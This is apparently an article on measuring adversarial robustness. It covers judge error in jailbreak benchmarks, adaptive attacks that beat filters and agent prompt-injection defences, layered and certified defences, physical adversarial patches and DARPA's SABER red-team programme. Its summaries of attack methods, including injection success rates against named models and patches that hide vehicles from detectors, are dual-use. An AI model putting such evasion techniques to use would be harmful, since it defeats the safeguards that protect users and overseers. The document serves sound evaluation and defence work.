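If the 192 responses were independent, the interval for violent crimes, with 3 violating responses, would run from 0.5% to 4.5%, and the interval for indiscriminate weapons, with 7, from 1.8% to 7.3%. These intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the two categories could be due to chance. The responses also aren't fully independent, because all three violations for violent crimes may have come from one badly handled prompt.

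The rise under attack is much larger than this uncertainty. The rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and even a true baseline of 4.5% would leave a gap of 12 points. But the baseline is low partly by design. The team screened about 12,000 prompts on 12 models, kept those with at least two unsafe responses and then preferred prompts that most models had answered safely. This selection leaves room for an attack to raise the rate, but it also means that 11.08% isn't an estimate of how often models respond badly to harmful requests in general.

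### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A larger test reduces sampling error but not judge error. When Nguyen and colleagues compared judges, attacks translated into rarely used languages ranked first of eight methods, with a 96.0% success rate, if success meant the absence of refusal phrases. The same attacks ranked last, with 2.7%, when another language model judged whether the answer was useful. Of the 50 final responses from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

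*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on responses to jailbreaks. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. For plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, one judge was right only 45% of the time. In one comparison, an attack that generates many candidates and keeps the best looked strongest, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because their verdicts were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

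The "coin flip" in the paper's title applies only to responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, because the researchers asked people to label only those. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy over a whole test would probably be higher. The result still matters because the flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate.

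If a tester knows how often a judge errs, there is a standard correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt to language models. Let $\theta$ be the true share of violating responses, $m$ the share of violating responses that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged responses is

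$$p = \theta(1-m) + (1-\theta)f$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{1 - m - f}$$

For example, if a judge flags 20% of responses, misses 10% of violating responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, the corrected violation rate is $0.15/0.85$, or 17.6%.

The correction makes the estimate less certain because the tester has to estimate $m$ and $f$ from a limited number of human labels. Let $n$ be the number of responses in the test, and $n_v$ and $n_s$ the numbers of violating and safe responses that people labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

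$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_s} + \theta^2\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_v}}{(1-m-f)^2}$$

In the example, 2,000 test responses give the uncorrected 20% a margin of 1.8 points. With 200 human labels of each kind, the corrected 17.6% has a margin of 3.7 points. Testing another 10,000 responses would barely narrow the corrected margin, since most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. As a judge approaches random guessing, $m + f$ approaches 1 and the denominator approaches zero, so small errors in $m$ and $f$ cause large errors in the result.

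### Why the published error rates don't fit

MLCommons compared its judge's verdicts with human labels on 859 responses from 15 seeds, 10 attacks and 12 models. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability score of 0.88. One person labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The team had chosen a judge that missed few violations, accepting more false alarms.

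Putting these rates into the correction gives an impossible answer. For the responses under attack,

$$\theta = \frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{1 - 0.164 - 0.379} = -0.42$$

and the baseline comes out at −59%. The reason is simple. Even if no model had produced a single violating response, a judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses would have reported a rate of about 37.9%. It reported 18.65%. Even the most successful category of attack, at 35.7%, falls below that floor. The calibration error rates therefore can't have held unchanged in the main test.

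Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of violating responses differs between the calibration set and the test, as long as $m$ and $f$ stay the same. Here $f$ must have changed, most likely because the main test contained many more plain refusals, which a judge rarely flags, and fewer of the strange or ambiguous responses that it tends to misjudge. The calibration set also had no examples of two attacks that the team added later.

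The main results limit how high the false-alarm rate $f$ can be. If the judge flags violating responses at least as often, proportionally, as safe ones, $f$ can't exceed the share of all responses flagged, apart from sampling error. On that assumption, $f$ was at most about 19% under attack, 11% on plain prompts, and 1.6% on plain prompts about violent crimes.

These limits still leave a wide range of possible results. Suppose the judge missed 16.4% of violating responses, both on plain prompts and under attack. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses in both conditions, the true violation rates were about 8% and 17%, and the Resilience Gap was somewhat larger than reported. If it wrongly flagged 2% on plain prompts and 10% under attack, the true rates were 11.1% and 11.8%, and the gap nearly disappears. The second case is quite plausible, because Maple and colleagues say that responses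 to jailbreaks are harder to judge.

The rates for different hazards were closer together under attack (14.78% to 22.66%) than on plain prompts (1.56% to 20.31%), which also has two possible explanations. The team suggests that attacks disguise the request, so the rates rise most for the hazards that models normally refuse most often. A judge that wrongly flagged a similar share of jailbreak responses on every topic would also make the rates more similar. Human labels on a random sample from the main test could show which explanation is right.

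The team advises against treating its absolute rates as precise. That warning is too mild for the 18.65% figure, which can't be corrected even with the published error rates. The 21-point average gap for the accessible models, along with plenty of other evidence, makes it reasonable to believe that jailbreaks work on some of these models, but it isn't reasonable to use the benchmark's percentages to estimate how often they work.

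### Judge error and rankings

Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, because comparison with a reference system absorbs part of the error that all systems share. Shared error leaves the order of the systems intact, apart from sampling noise, but it changes the grades, because false alarms pull them all towards the middle. Suppose the reference system's true rate is 5% and another model's is 20%, so the true ratio is 4 and the model is graded Poor. A judge that misses 16.4% of violating responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would give measured rates of 13.7% and 24.7%. The ratio would fall to 1.8, and the model's grade would become Fair.

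If a judge's error rates differ between systems, it can rank them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's scores put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The standard correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, widened this false gap to 33 points. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points in the wrong direction, so a tester would have been very confident in the wrong ranking.

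A different method, calibrated on each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and treating any comparison with caution if the rates differ. The danger of differing error rates is at least as great in a jailbreak test, where one model may refuse in a single sentence while another writes a long story that comes close to answering.

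Testers can avoid carrying error rates over from one set of responses to another by having people check a random sample from the test itself. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 2,000 responses. Reviewers label 100 of the flagged responses and 100 of the others, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and find 60 and 3 violating responses. The estimated true rate is

$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 3\% = 14.4\%$$

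with a margin of about three points. Most of that margin comes from the unflagged responses, because there are four times as many of them, so extra labels should go there first. To compare models or measure a Resilience Gap, the tester has to repeat the check for each model in each condition. For eight models with and without attacks, this comes to 3,200 labels, nearly four times as many as MLCommons collected.

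## Measuring whether a defence works

Bastian gives figures for two ways of defending the propaganda monitor described earlier. Integrity checks such as spell checking bring a "74% attack reduction", and adversarial training on altered text brings 83%. These presumably mean fewer successful attacks. If attacks succeed at a rate $s_0$ without the defence and $s_1$ with it, the reduction is

$$1 - \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

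The slides do not give $s_0$, the attack's success rate without the defence, so a 74% reduction could mean a drop from 50% to 13%, or from 4% to about 1%. With ten independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once at the 13% rate, and about a 10% chance at the 1% rate.

The slides also omit which attacks the testers ran and whether those attacks took the defence into account. A spell checker can catch three of the four kinds of text edit that Bastian lists, but it misses word substitution because the new word is spelled correctly. Suppose testers use all four equally often, each works equally well, and the spell checker undoes everything except the substitutions. The test will show a 75% reduction in successful attacks, yet an attacker who knows about the spell checker can substitute words every time and succeed as often as before. The 83% figure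 has the same problem if the testers used the same kinds of edit in the test as in the training.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, whereas a fixed attack is prepared without reference to that defence, often years earlier.

### Designing an adaptive attack

The tester starts by working out what the defence relies on. A spell checker relies on hostile edits producing misspellings, and a filter model relies on attacks resembling the ones in its training data. The tester then adds that condition to the search. If a detector gives each input a suspicion score $h$ and raises an alarm above a threshold $\tau$, the evasion problem from earlier becomes

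$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f_w(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; h(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

A fixed attack is not designed to evade the detector, so the detector may catch it easily. An adaptive attack searches only for inputs that fool both the model and the detector. If it finds none, the tester still has to check that the search works, for example by running it with the detector switched off.

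*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) recommends starting with the simplest attack that could work, because its failures are easier to diagnose. A complicated defence often depends on one or two components, so the attack can concentrate on those. The quantity that the search maximises must also track the attack's success, because otherwise even a perfect search can end at an input that fails to achieve the attacker's goal.

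### The record of broken defences

Early defences against evasion often made gradients useless to the attacker. In defensive distillation, developers train a second model on the probabilities that a first model outputs, instead of plain labels. This tends to make the second model's internal scores very large, which flattens the gradient of the loss. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had defeated this defence by 2017 with attacks that used the scores directly.

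The toy vehicle detector shows why this works. Suppose its developer multiplies every weight by 1,000. The photograph that scored 0.5 now scores 500, but every photograph still gets the same answer. The usual loss depends on the probability of "vehicle", which is $1/(1+e^{-500})$. A computer rounds this to exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are zero, and a standard attack has no gradient to show which way to change each pixel. A naive test would therefore show perfect robustness. An attacker who instead follows the gradient of the score can make the same tiny changes as before and lower the score from 500 to −500.

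In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* circumvented seven of nine defences, all seven of which relied on hidden gradients. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the image. Such a filter changes the image only slightly, so the attacker can compute gradients as if it returned the image unchanged. Others added randomness, which the attacker can overcome by averaging the gradient over many random draws. One of the two defences that did not hide gradients, a form of adversarial training, still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

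Four years later, Bastian's table of defences still listed gradient hiding against both white-box and black-box evasion, and defensive distillation against black-box evasion. The 2018 results contradict the white-box entry. The black-box entries are doubtful too, because hiding a gradient does not change which inputs the model gets wrong. In the toy example, any attack prepared on the original detector also works on the one with larger weights.

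By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only known techniques. One common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, which meant the attack targeted the earlier defence's weak point and was not adapted to the new one.

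Croce and Hein (2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers cannot weaken it through poor tuning, and it counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One of the four, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

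RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes it as listing more than 120 defences, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The second figure is needed because adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated, as Tramèr and colleagues insist. AutoAttack can show that a defence is broken, but passing it is only a minimum standard.

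### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models largely repeated this history. Many developers tested defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and injections, or with general-purpose searches on small budgets. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve such defences. Some add reminders to the prompt, while others train the model on known attacks, use a separate filter model, or plant a secret test that an injection should disturb.

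The researchers had four methods of attack: following gradients, training an attacker model by reinforcement learning, having a language model revise its attacks in a guided search, and running a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. They chose whichever methods seemed most likely to work on each defence. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

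Nasr and colleagues also ran the guided search without any added defence, so their prompt-injection results are unusually informative. These are some of the rates on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries each. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and PIGuard is a filter model.

| Model and defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed, no attack |
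|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

On Gemini, PIGuard appears to stop the fixed attack completely. Against the adaptive attack, it prevents 29% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the agent completes only about half as many of its ordinary tasks. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack can't test the defence because it never succeeds even without one.

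Spotlighting, a defence based on prompting, lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases each, the 95% interval for that difference is about 13 to 42 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting offer no improvement over an undefended model, which is right for Gemini but too strong for GPT-5 Mini. They ran one search per case and expect that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini's resistance. They may well be right, but the delay would still matter to an owner who can block an account after 50 queries.

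In the human contest, participants' submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.3% of the time without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% of the time with it. The people who attempted the two versions probably differed in skill, practice or persistence; the filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to hijack. To measure a defence's effect, a tester needs the same attackers to put the same effort into both versions.

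The study left out one important family of defences, in which an agent plans its steps before it reads any outside content, as in CaMeL. Its results therefore do not show that every possible defence fails. In most of the chosen cases, an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attack would have failed by design. Nasr and colleagues caution that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

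### Results from 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap. On a small Qwen model, the success rate of the most effective attack against each set-up averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But they tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable, so easier cases may account for part of the rise. Their own defence, which trains a model to check each action against the user's request, kept the success rate of every adaptive attack below 10%, or at most three successes in 40. Nobody outside the team had yet tried to break it.

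A defence can also look effective because it was tested against a weak attacker. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacked one undefended model with two methods. A white-box gradient search succeeded 24.1% of the time, and a black-box search led by a language model succeeded 45.2% of the time. The gradient search did worse despite having more access to the model because it was unstable on a practical budget.

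*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) varied the attacker's ability. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked on each of 100 cases, sharing notes and a total of up to 320 queries. When three weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all of the cases at 150 queries. When the attacker was also Argon, the defending model resisted in 87% of cases at 150 queries and 66% after 320. Testing with only the weaker attackers would therefore have overstated Argon's resistance.

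Attackers also did better when they could learn from their successes. Against Argon's attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% of cases when the attackers worked from a fixed list of strategies, but in only 5% when they started with an empty list and added to it after each success. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model. They also set harmless goals, such as logging a blood pressure reading, so that a model could not resist merely by recognising danger. Their figures measure how well the models keep to the user's instructions, and a deployed product with all its defences might do better.

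OpenAI trains against an attacker that keeps adapting, much like the adversarial training for image models that survived in 2018. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model of the same name, trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-5.6 then trained on its attacks. In scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any earlier model in the comparison. This is progress, but GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing, so a different attacker might find gaps that it misses. On other strong attacks and task types kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The paper calls robustness "far from solved".

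Ordinary code can be a better defence than a model when the rule is simple. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks meant to extract secrets. Every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The filter suits this task because a program can search a reply for a known secret. It is much harder to write a rule that determines whether the user wanted a particular payment.

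### What to measure, including the costs

A test of a defence needs four success rates: those of fixed and adaptive attacks, each with and without the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses three of them on identical cases, omitting the adaptive attack on the undefended system. Without that rate, a tester can see that an adaptive attack beats the defence but not whether the defence made the attack any harder. The adaptive attack should also be tailored separately to the defended and undefended systems, with the same budget for each.

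Suppose a company tests a filter for its email assistant and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeed | 40% | 2% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeed, 100 queries each | 85% | 60% |
| User tasks completed, no attack | 90% | 84% |
| Harmless emails flagged | – | 1.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4% |
| Median response time | 2.0 s | 2.6 s |
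| Cost per 1,000 emails | $4.00 | $5.20 |

The vendor could advertise a 95% reduction based on the first row, but the second row shows 29%. If the company receives 10,000 harmless emails a day, the filter also flags 150 of them, which someone must review or leave unread. Whether the filter is worth having depends on how many attackers would bother to adapt.

Defences can make a system less useful or increase the computation it needs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a prompt that reminds a model to refuse harmful requests. The attack success rate stayed about the same, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 39%. Some defences multiply the computation needed. MELON, one of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the model twice, and others query it several times on altered copies of the prompt. Nasr and colleagues also doubt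 that the filters they tested would keep even their modest protection if owners set the thresholds to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

If a defence raises alarms, the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm. This rule is fair if the alarm stops the agent, but too generous to the defence if the alarm is only logged.

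An average can also hide a defence's weakness against one kind of attack, and an attacker free to choose would pick that kind. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), attackers adapted to a guard called SkillSonar and had the same budget with and without it. The guard cut the success rate of attacks on privacy and data flow from 43.3% to 8.3%, a reduction of 81%, but it cut the rate for attacks on the agent's specifications only from 53.3% to 43.3%, a reduction of 19%.

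### Layered defences

It is tempting to multiply the results of separate defences. If spell checking leaves 26% of successful attacks and adversarial training leaves 17%, the two together would seem to leave about 4%. This works only if the defences fail independently. When two filters let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same set of attacks, the share that passes both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, d_1 d_2$$

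where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures and $d_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of filter $i$'s results, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%. An adaptive attacker then makes matters worse by searching for exactly the inputs that both filters miss.

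Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, one at a time, on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. Without a safeguard, attacks succeeded 74% of the time. One safeguard, a separate model that judges prompts and responses, cut that rate to 3%. The other six left it between 65% and 75%.

Multiplying those six rates gives 14%, which is too low mainly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. Counting them once gives 64%. Alotaibi and Ahmed made a better estimate, 47%, by counting the harmful requests that got past all six layers in separate tests. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. Combining the layers did help, since the best single layer let 65% through, but the improvement was less than half of that estimated from the separate tests.

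The full set of seven safeguards also refused more harmless prompts than expected, 83% rather than the 60% predicted from the separate tests. Some safeguards change the prompt or the instructions that later ones receive, and together they caused refusals that none caused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the full set refused 398.

The strongest layer, the judging model, was not equally strong against every attack. A second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The models in this study are small and dated, so the percentages won't apply to current products. The method still applies, and testers should attack the assembled system because testing the parts separately doesn't predict how the whole will perform.

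### Certified robustness

All these results depend on which attacks the evaluators tried. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the output. The best-known method for large image models is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight bound in 2019.

The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, runs the model on each copy and outputs the most common answer. Suppose a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, more than half, gives "vehicle". An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, every other answer lies behind a flat boundary in the direction of the attacker's move. Along that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, so a boundary that cuts off a share $1-p$ of the copies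 must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. "Vehicle" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. The answer therefore cannot change while the overall size of the alteration (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. This guarantee would not cover the attack on the toy detector, which changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, for an overall size of 1. A change of 0.32 spread evenly over the same image is 0.0032 per pixel, less than one brightness level in an ordinary photograph. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the model less accurate.

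The system can only estimate $p$ from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/1000}$, or 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. Certifying this one image takes 1,000 runs of the model, and a much larger radius would need more noise or far more runs.

The proof covers only whether the answer changes, so a wrong answer can be certified too. Testers should report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The proof also covers only small overall changes to pixels. A 20-by-20-pixel sticker that changes each pixel by 0.5 makes an overall change of 10, about 30 times the radius in the example. The proof does not cover cropping, poisoned training data or a stolen model. Text usually has no suitable measure of distance, because a one-word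 edit can reverse the meaning.

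## Field trials and mission-level measures

The owner of a driverless truck wants to know whether it will still deliver its load under attack. Measuring the drop in its vision model's accuracy is not enough to answer this, because the rest of the system can compensate for the model's errors or make them worse.

### How a system absorbs or amplifies errors

Suppose the truck looks for people with an ordinary camera that finds 90% of them and a thermal camera that finds 80%, and that the two cameras' misses are independent. If the truck brakes when either camera reports a person, it detects 98% of people. An attack that cuts the ordinary camera's rate to 40% lowers this to 88%. If the truck brakes only when both cameras report a person, the same attack lowers its detection rate from 72% to 32%. The model's detection rate falls by 50 points in both cases, but the system's falls by 10 points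 under the first rule and 40 under the second. Requiring both cameras to agree is safer against an attack that makes the ordinary camera report people who aren't there.

Tracking over time can also hide a model's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites experiments by another group in which attacks that caused over 70% misdetection could still have no effect on the car once the test included tracking, planning and control. For example, a simple tracker might forget an object only after 30 missed frames in a row, which is one second of video. If an attack makes the detector miss 70% of frames at random, a run of 30 misses occurs about once every 80 minutes. If the misses instead come in two-second blocks, the tracker loses the object in every block.

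A small model error can also cause a large delay. Suppose the truck normally covers 10 km in 30 minutes, an average of 20 km/h. An attacker places five printed objects along the road, and each makes the vision model report an obstacle for one second. The model is wrong for five seconds out of 1,800, or 0.3% of the time. But in its fallback mode, the truck stops until a remote operator clears it to continue. If each stop lasts two minutes, the trip takes 40 minutes and the average speed falls to 15 km/h.

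The operator's workload matters as much as the model here. An operator who supervises only this truck might clear each stop in 20 seconds, keeping the average speed near 19 km/h, while one who supervises six trucks might need the full two minutes. A trial with one attentive engineer per truck would therefore underestimate the damage.

Some attacks work too fast for a person to intervene. The same 2026 paper on self-driving platforms cites road-surface patches that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time. An adversary may also cut the operator's link to the system. Militaries are adding AI to drones partly so that the drones can continue a mission after jamming breaks the link to the pilot, but without that link nobody can correct the AI.

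To measure what operators contribute, testers should give them a normal workload and not tell them which runs include an attack. Testers should record how often operators notice a wrong output, how long they take to act, and how often they override a correct output. Some runs should mix real obstacles with false ones, because an operator who has just dismissed five false obstacles may dismiss a real pedestrian. Continuing the trial for a while after the attack ends can also show whether operators have stopped trusting the system and drive the truck by hand, in which case the mission is still losing the benefit of the AI.

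### From altered images to the test range

Testers can approach field conditions in steps, each more realistic than the last and usually more expensive.

| Test | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack added to stored images | Thousands of trials at little cost | Printing, cameras and movement |
| Closed-loop simulation, in which the vehicle's actions change what it sees next | Tracking, planning and control | Real light, dirt and hardware |
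| Printed attack, photographed | Losses from the printer and camera | The vehicle's response |
| Real vehicle on a range | Real sensors and mechanics | Realistic operators and a free-thinking adversary |
| Operational exercise | Operators, time pressure and the need to gain access | A large number of trials |

An attack can lose strength between any two steps, as the RAND team's patches did between the computer and the drone's camera. The order of attacks can change too. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches to hide a car from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the model. One patch, 1.19 by 0.84 metres, lay on the car's roof. Another design used three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, and a third used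 strips on only two sides. For each design, the computer searched for the pattern that minimised

$$\max S + 0.01\,\text{NPS} + 2.5\,\text{TV}$$

where $\max S$ is the detector's highest confidence that an image contains an object. The NPS term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the TV term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

On digital images, the strips surrounding the car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by 85.5% on average. In the physical trials, the roof patch worked best, with a score ratio of 0.197 to 0.343, where a lower ratio means the patch suppressed more of the detector's confidence. Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the roof patch's consistent visibility. The strips are 20 centimetres wide, so they probably also lose detail sooner than the roof patch as the camera climbs.

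Subtracting one of these figures from the other would not give the size of the gap, because they are different measures for different patches. The reversal is more useful, because it shows that a tester who took only the best digital attack to the range would have missed the best physical attack. Woo and Lee also simulated weather while designing their patches to prepare them for the field, but found that this did not necessarily help and could make the patches worse.

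Even the physical figures measure the detector's confidence, not whether it found the car. If the detector normally gives the car a score of 0.95, a ratio of 0.197 lowers the score to 0.19 and a ratio of 0.343 to 0.33. A system that reports everything above 0.25 would miss the car at 0.19 but find it at 0.33. A range trial also needs the usual control, which here is a plain sheet of the same size on the roof.

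Robots show a similar gap. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes patches against models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The patches caused failures on a real robot but had a larger effect in simulation, where a misled model led almost directly to a wrong movement. The real robot smoothed its path and had some mechanical slack, which partly made up for bad decisions. The real scenes also had more clutter, noise and motion blur.

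Attacks do not always lose effectiveness when they move from digital to physical tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its attack, AdvAD, kept a high success rate both when the researchers printed and photographed altered images and when they placed printed patches in real scenes. Running these as two experiments is good practice because it separates losses caused by printing and imaging from those caused by the scene. Because results vary across studies, assessors cannot predict a field result by reducing the digital result by a standard amount.

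### How SABER works

SABER, the DARPA programme introduced at the start, is the most ambitious public plan for testing attacks on AI in the field. DARPA argues in its March 2025 solicitation that earlier research gives a large upper bound on what such attacks can do, because researchers usually had direct control of the model's inputs and full access to its weights. That is a fair description of experiments that paste a patch onto a stored image, but their results are not strictly an upper bound on mission loss, as the example of the truck that stops for phantoms shows.

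The plan lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, a red team spends nine months attacking an autonomous ground vehicle and then nine months attacking a small helicopter-style drone. The last two months are for writing up the methods. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools and sets a baseline.

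The ground vehicle must drive itself across terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar. The drone must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission, mostly using cameras, and the red team tries to lower its success rate. DARPA expects the red team to deal with several sensors at once, so blinding one camera may not be enough.

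These do measure mission performance, but narrowly. Testers could not tell from average speed whether a vehicle drove slowly and safely around a false obstacle or hit a real one near the end of a fast run. They need a rule for scoring crashes and a separate crash count.

The red team can attack the AI by physical, cyber or electronic means, or attack the model itself. Bastian's slides mark eight points of attack along the pipeline, including arranging the surroundings so the system collects poisoned training data, breaking into the database, corrupting the link from a sensor, changing the model directly, and placing a patch or backdoor trigger where the system will see it. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that work in this area had been "overly focused on the model".

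The attack has to act through the AI, whatever route it takes. Stealing weights to design a better adversarial patch is in scope, and so is hacking a sensor feed to make the AI steer wrongly, but taking over the steering directly is not. DARPA also excluded language models and other generative AI. It does not fund defences, although the red team will give feedback to the vehicles' owners.

According to the solicitation, nobody will give the red team credentials, weights or backdoors before an attack. But in its answers to bidders, DARPA said that it would experiment with white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access and provide different amounts of information. Both could be true if the agency discloses more in later runs. The difference affects the scores because a team that has to steal the weights spends time and money doing so. A white-box run in which the team is given the weights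 leaves out that time and money, so the tester should either add an estimate of them or report the run separately.

Poisoning tests will be similarly realistic, because a real adversary can't be sure that developers will train on poisoned data. DARPA plans to test poisoned data pipelines, but it gave no guarantee when a bidder asked whether the vehicles' developers would retrain on the poisoned data. But if an attack fails, the model may have resisted the poison or never received any, so the testers need to record which data the developers used.

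Contractors develop attacks and combine them into a toolkit, existing research groups supply the vehicles, and a government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates them. The government team therefore scores its own attacks, which is a weakness. A separate group should at least set the scoring rules and check the logs.

### Progress in 2026

DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from 1 February 2026. BidPulsar (2026), a site that republishes procurement notices, lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). HigherGov (2026), another procurement site, lists 51 bids for the BAE contract and an end date of 31 January 2028. In May, the software company Kitware (2026)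 announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

Kitware's announcement and the headline about BAE both describe the work partly as protection, but SABER funds only attacks and assessment, so fixing the weaknesses they reveal will need a separate budget.

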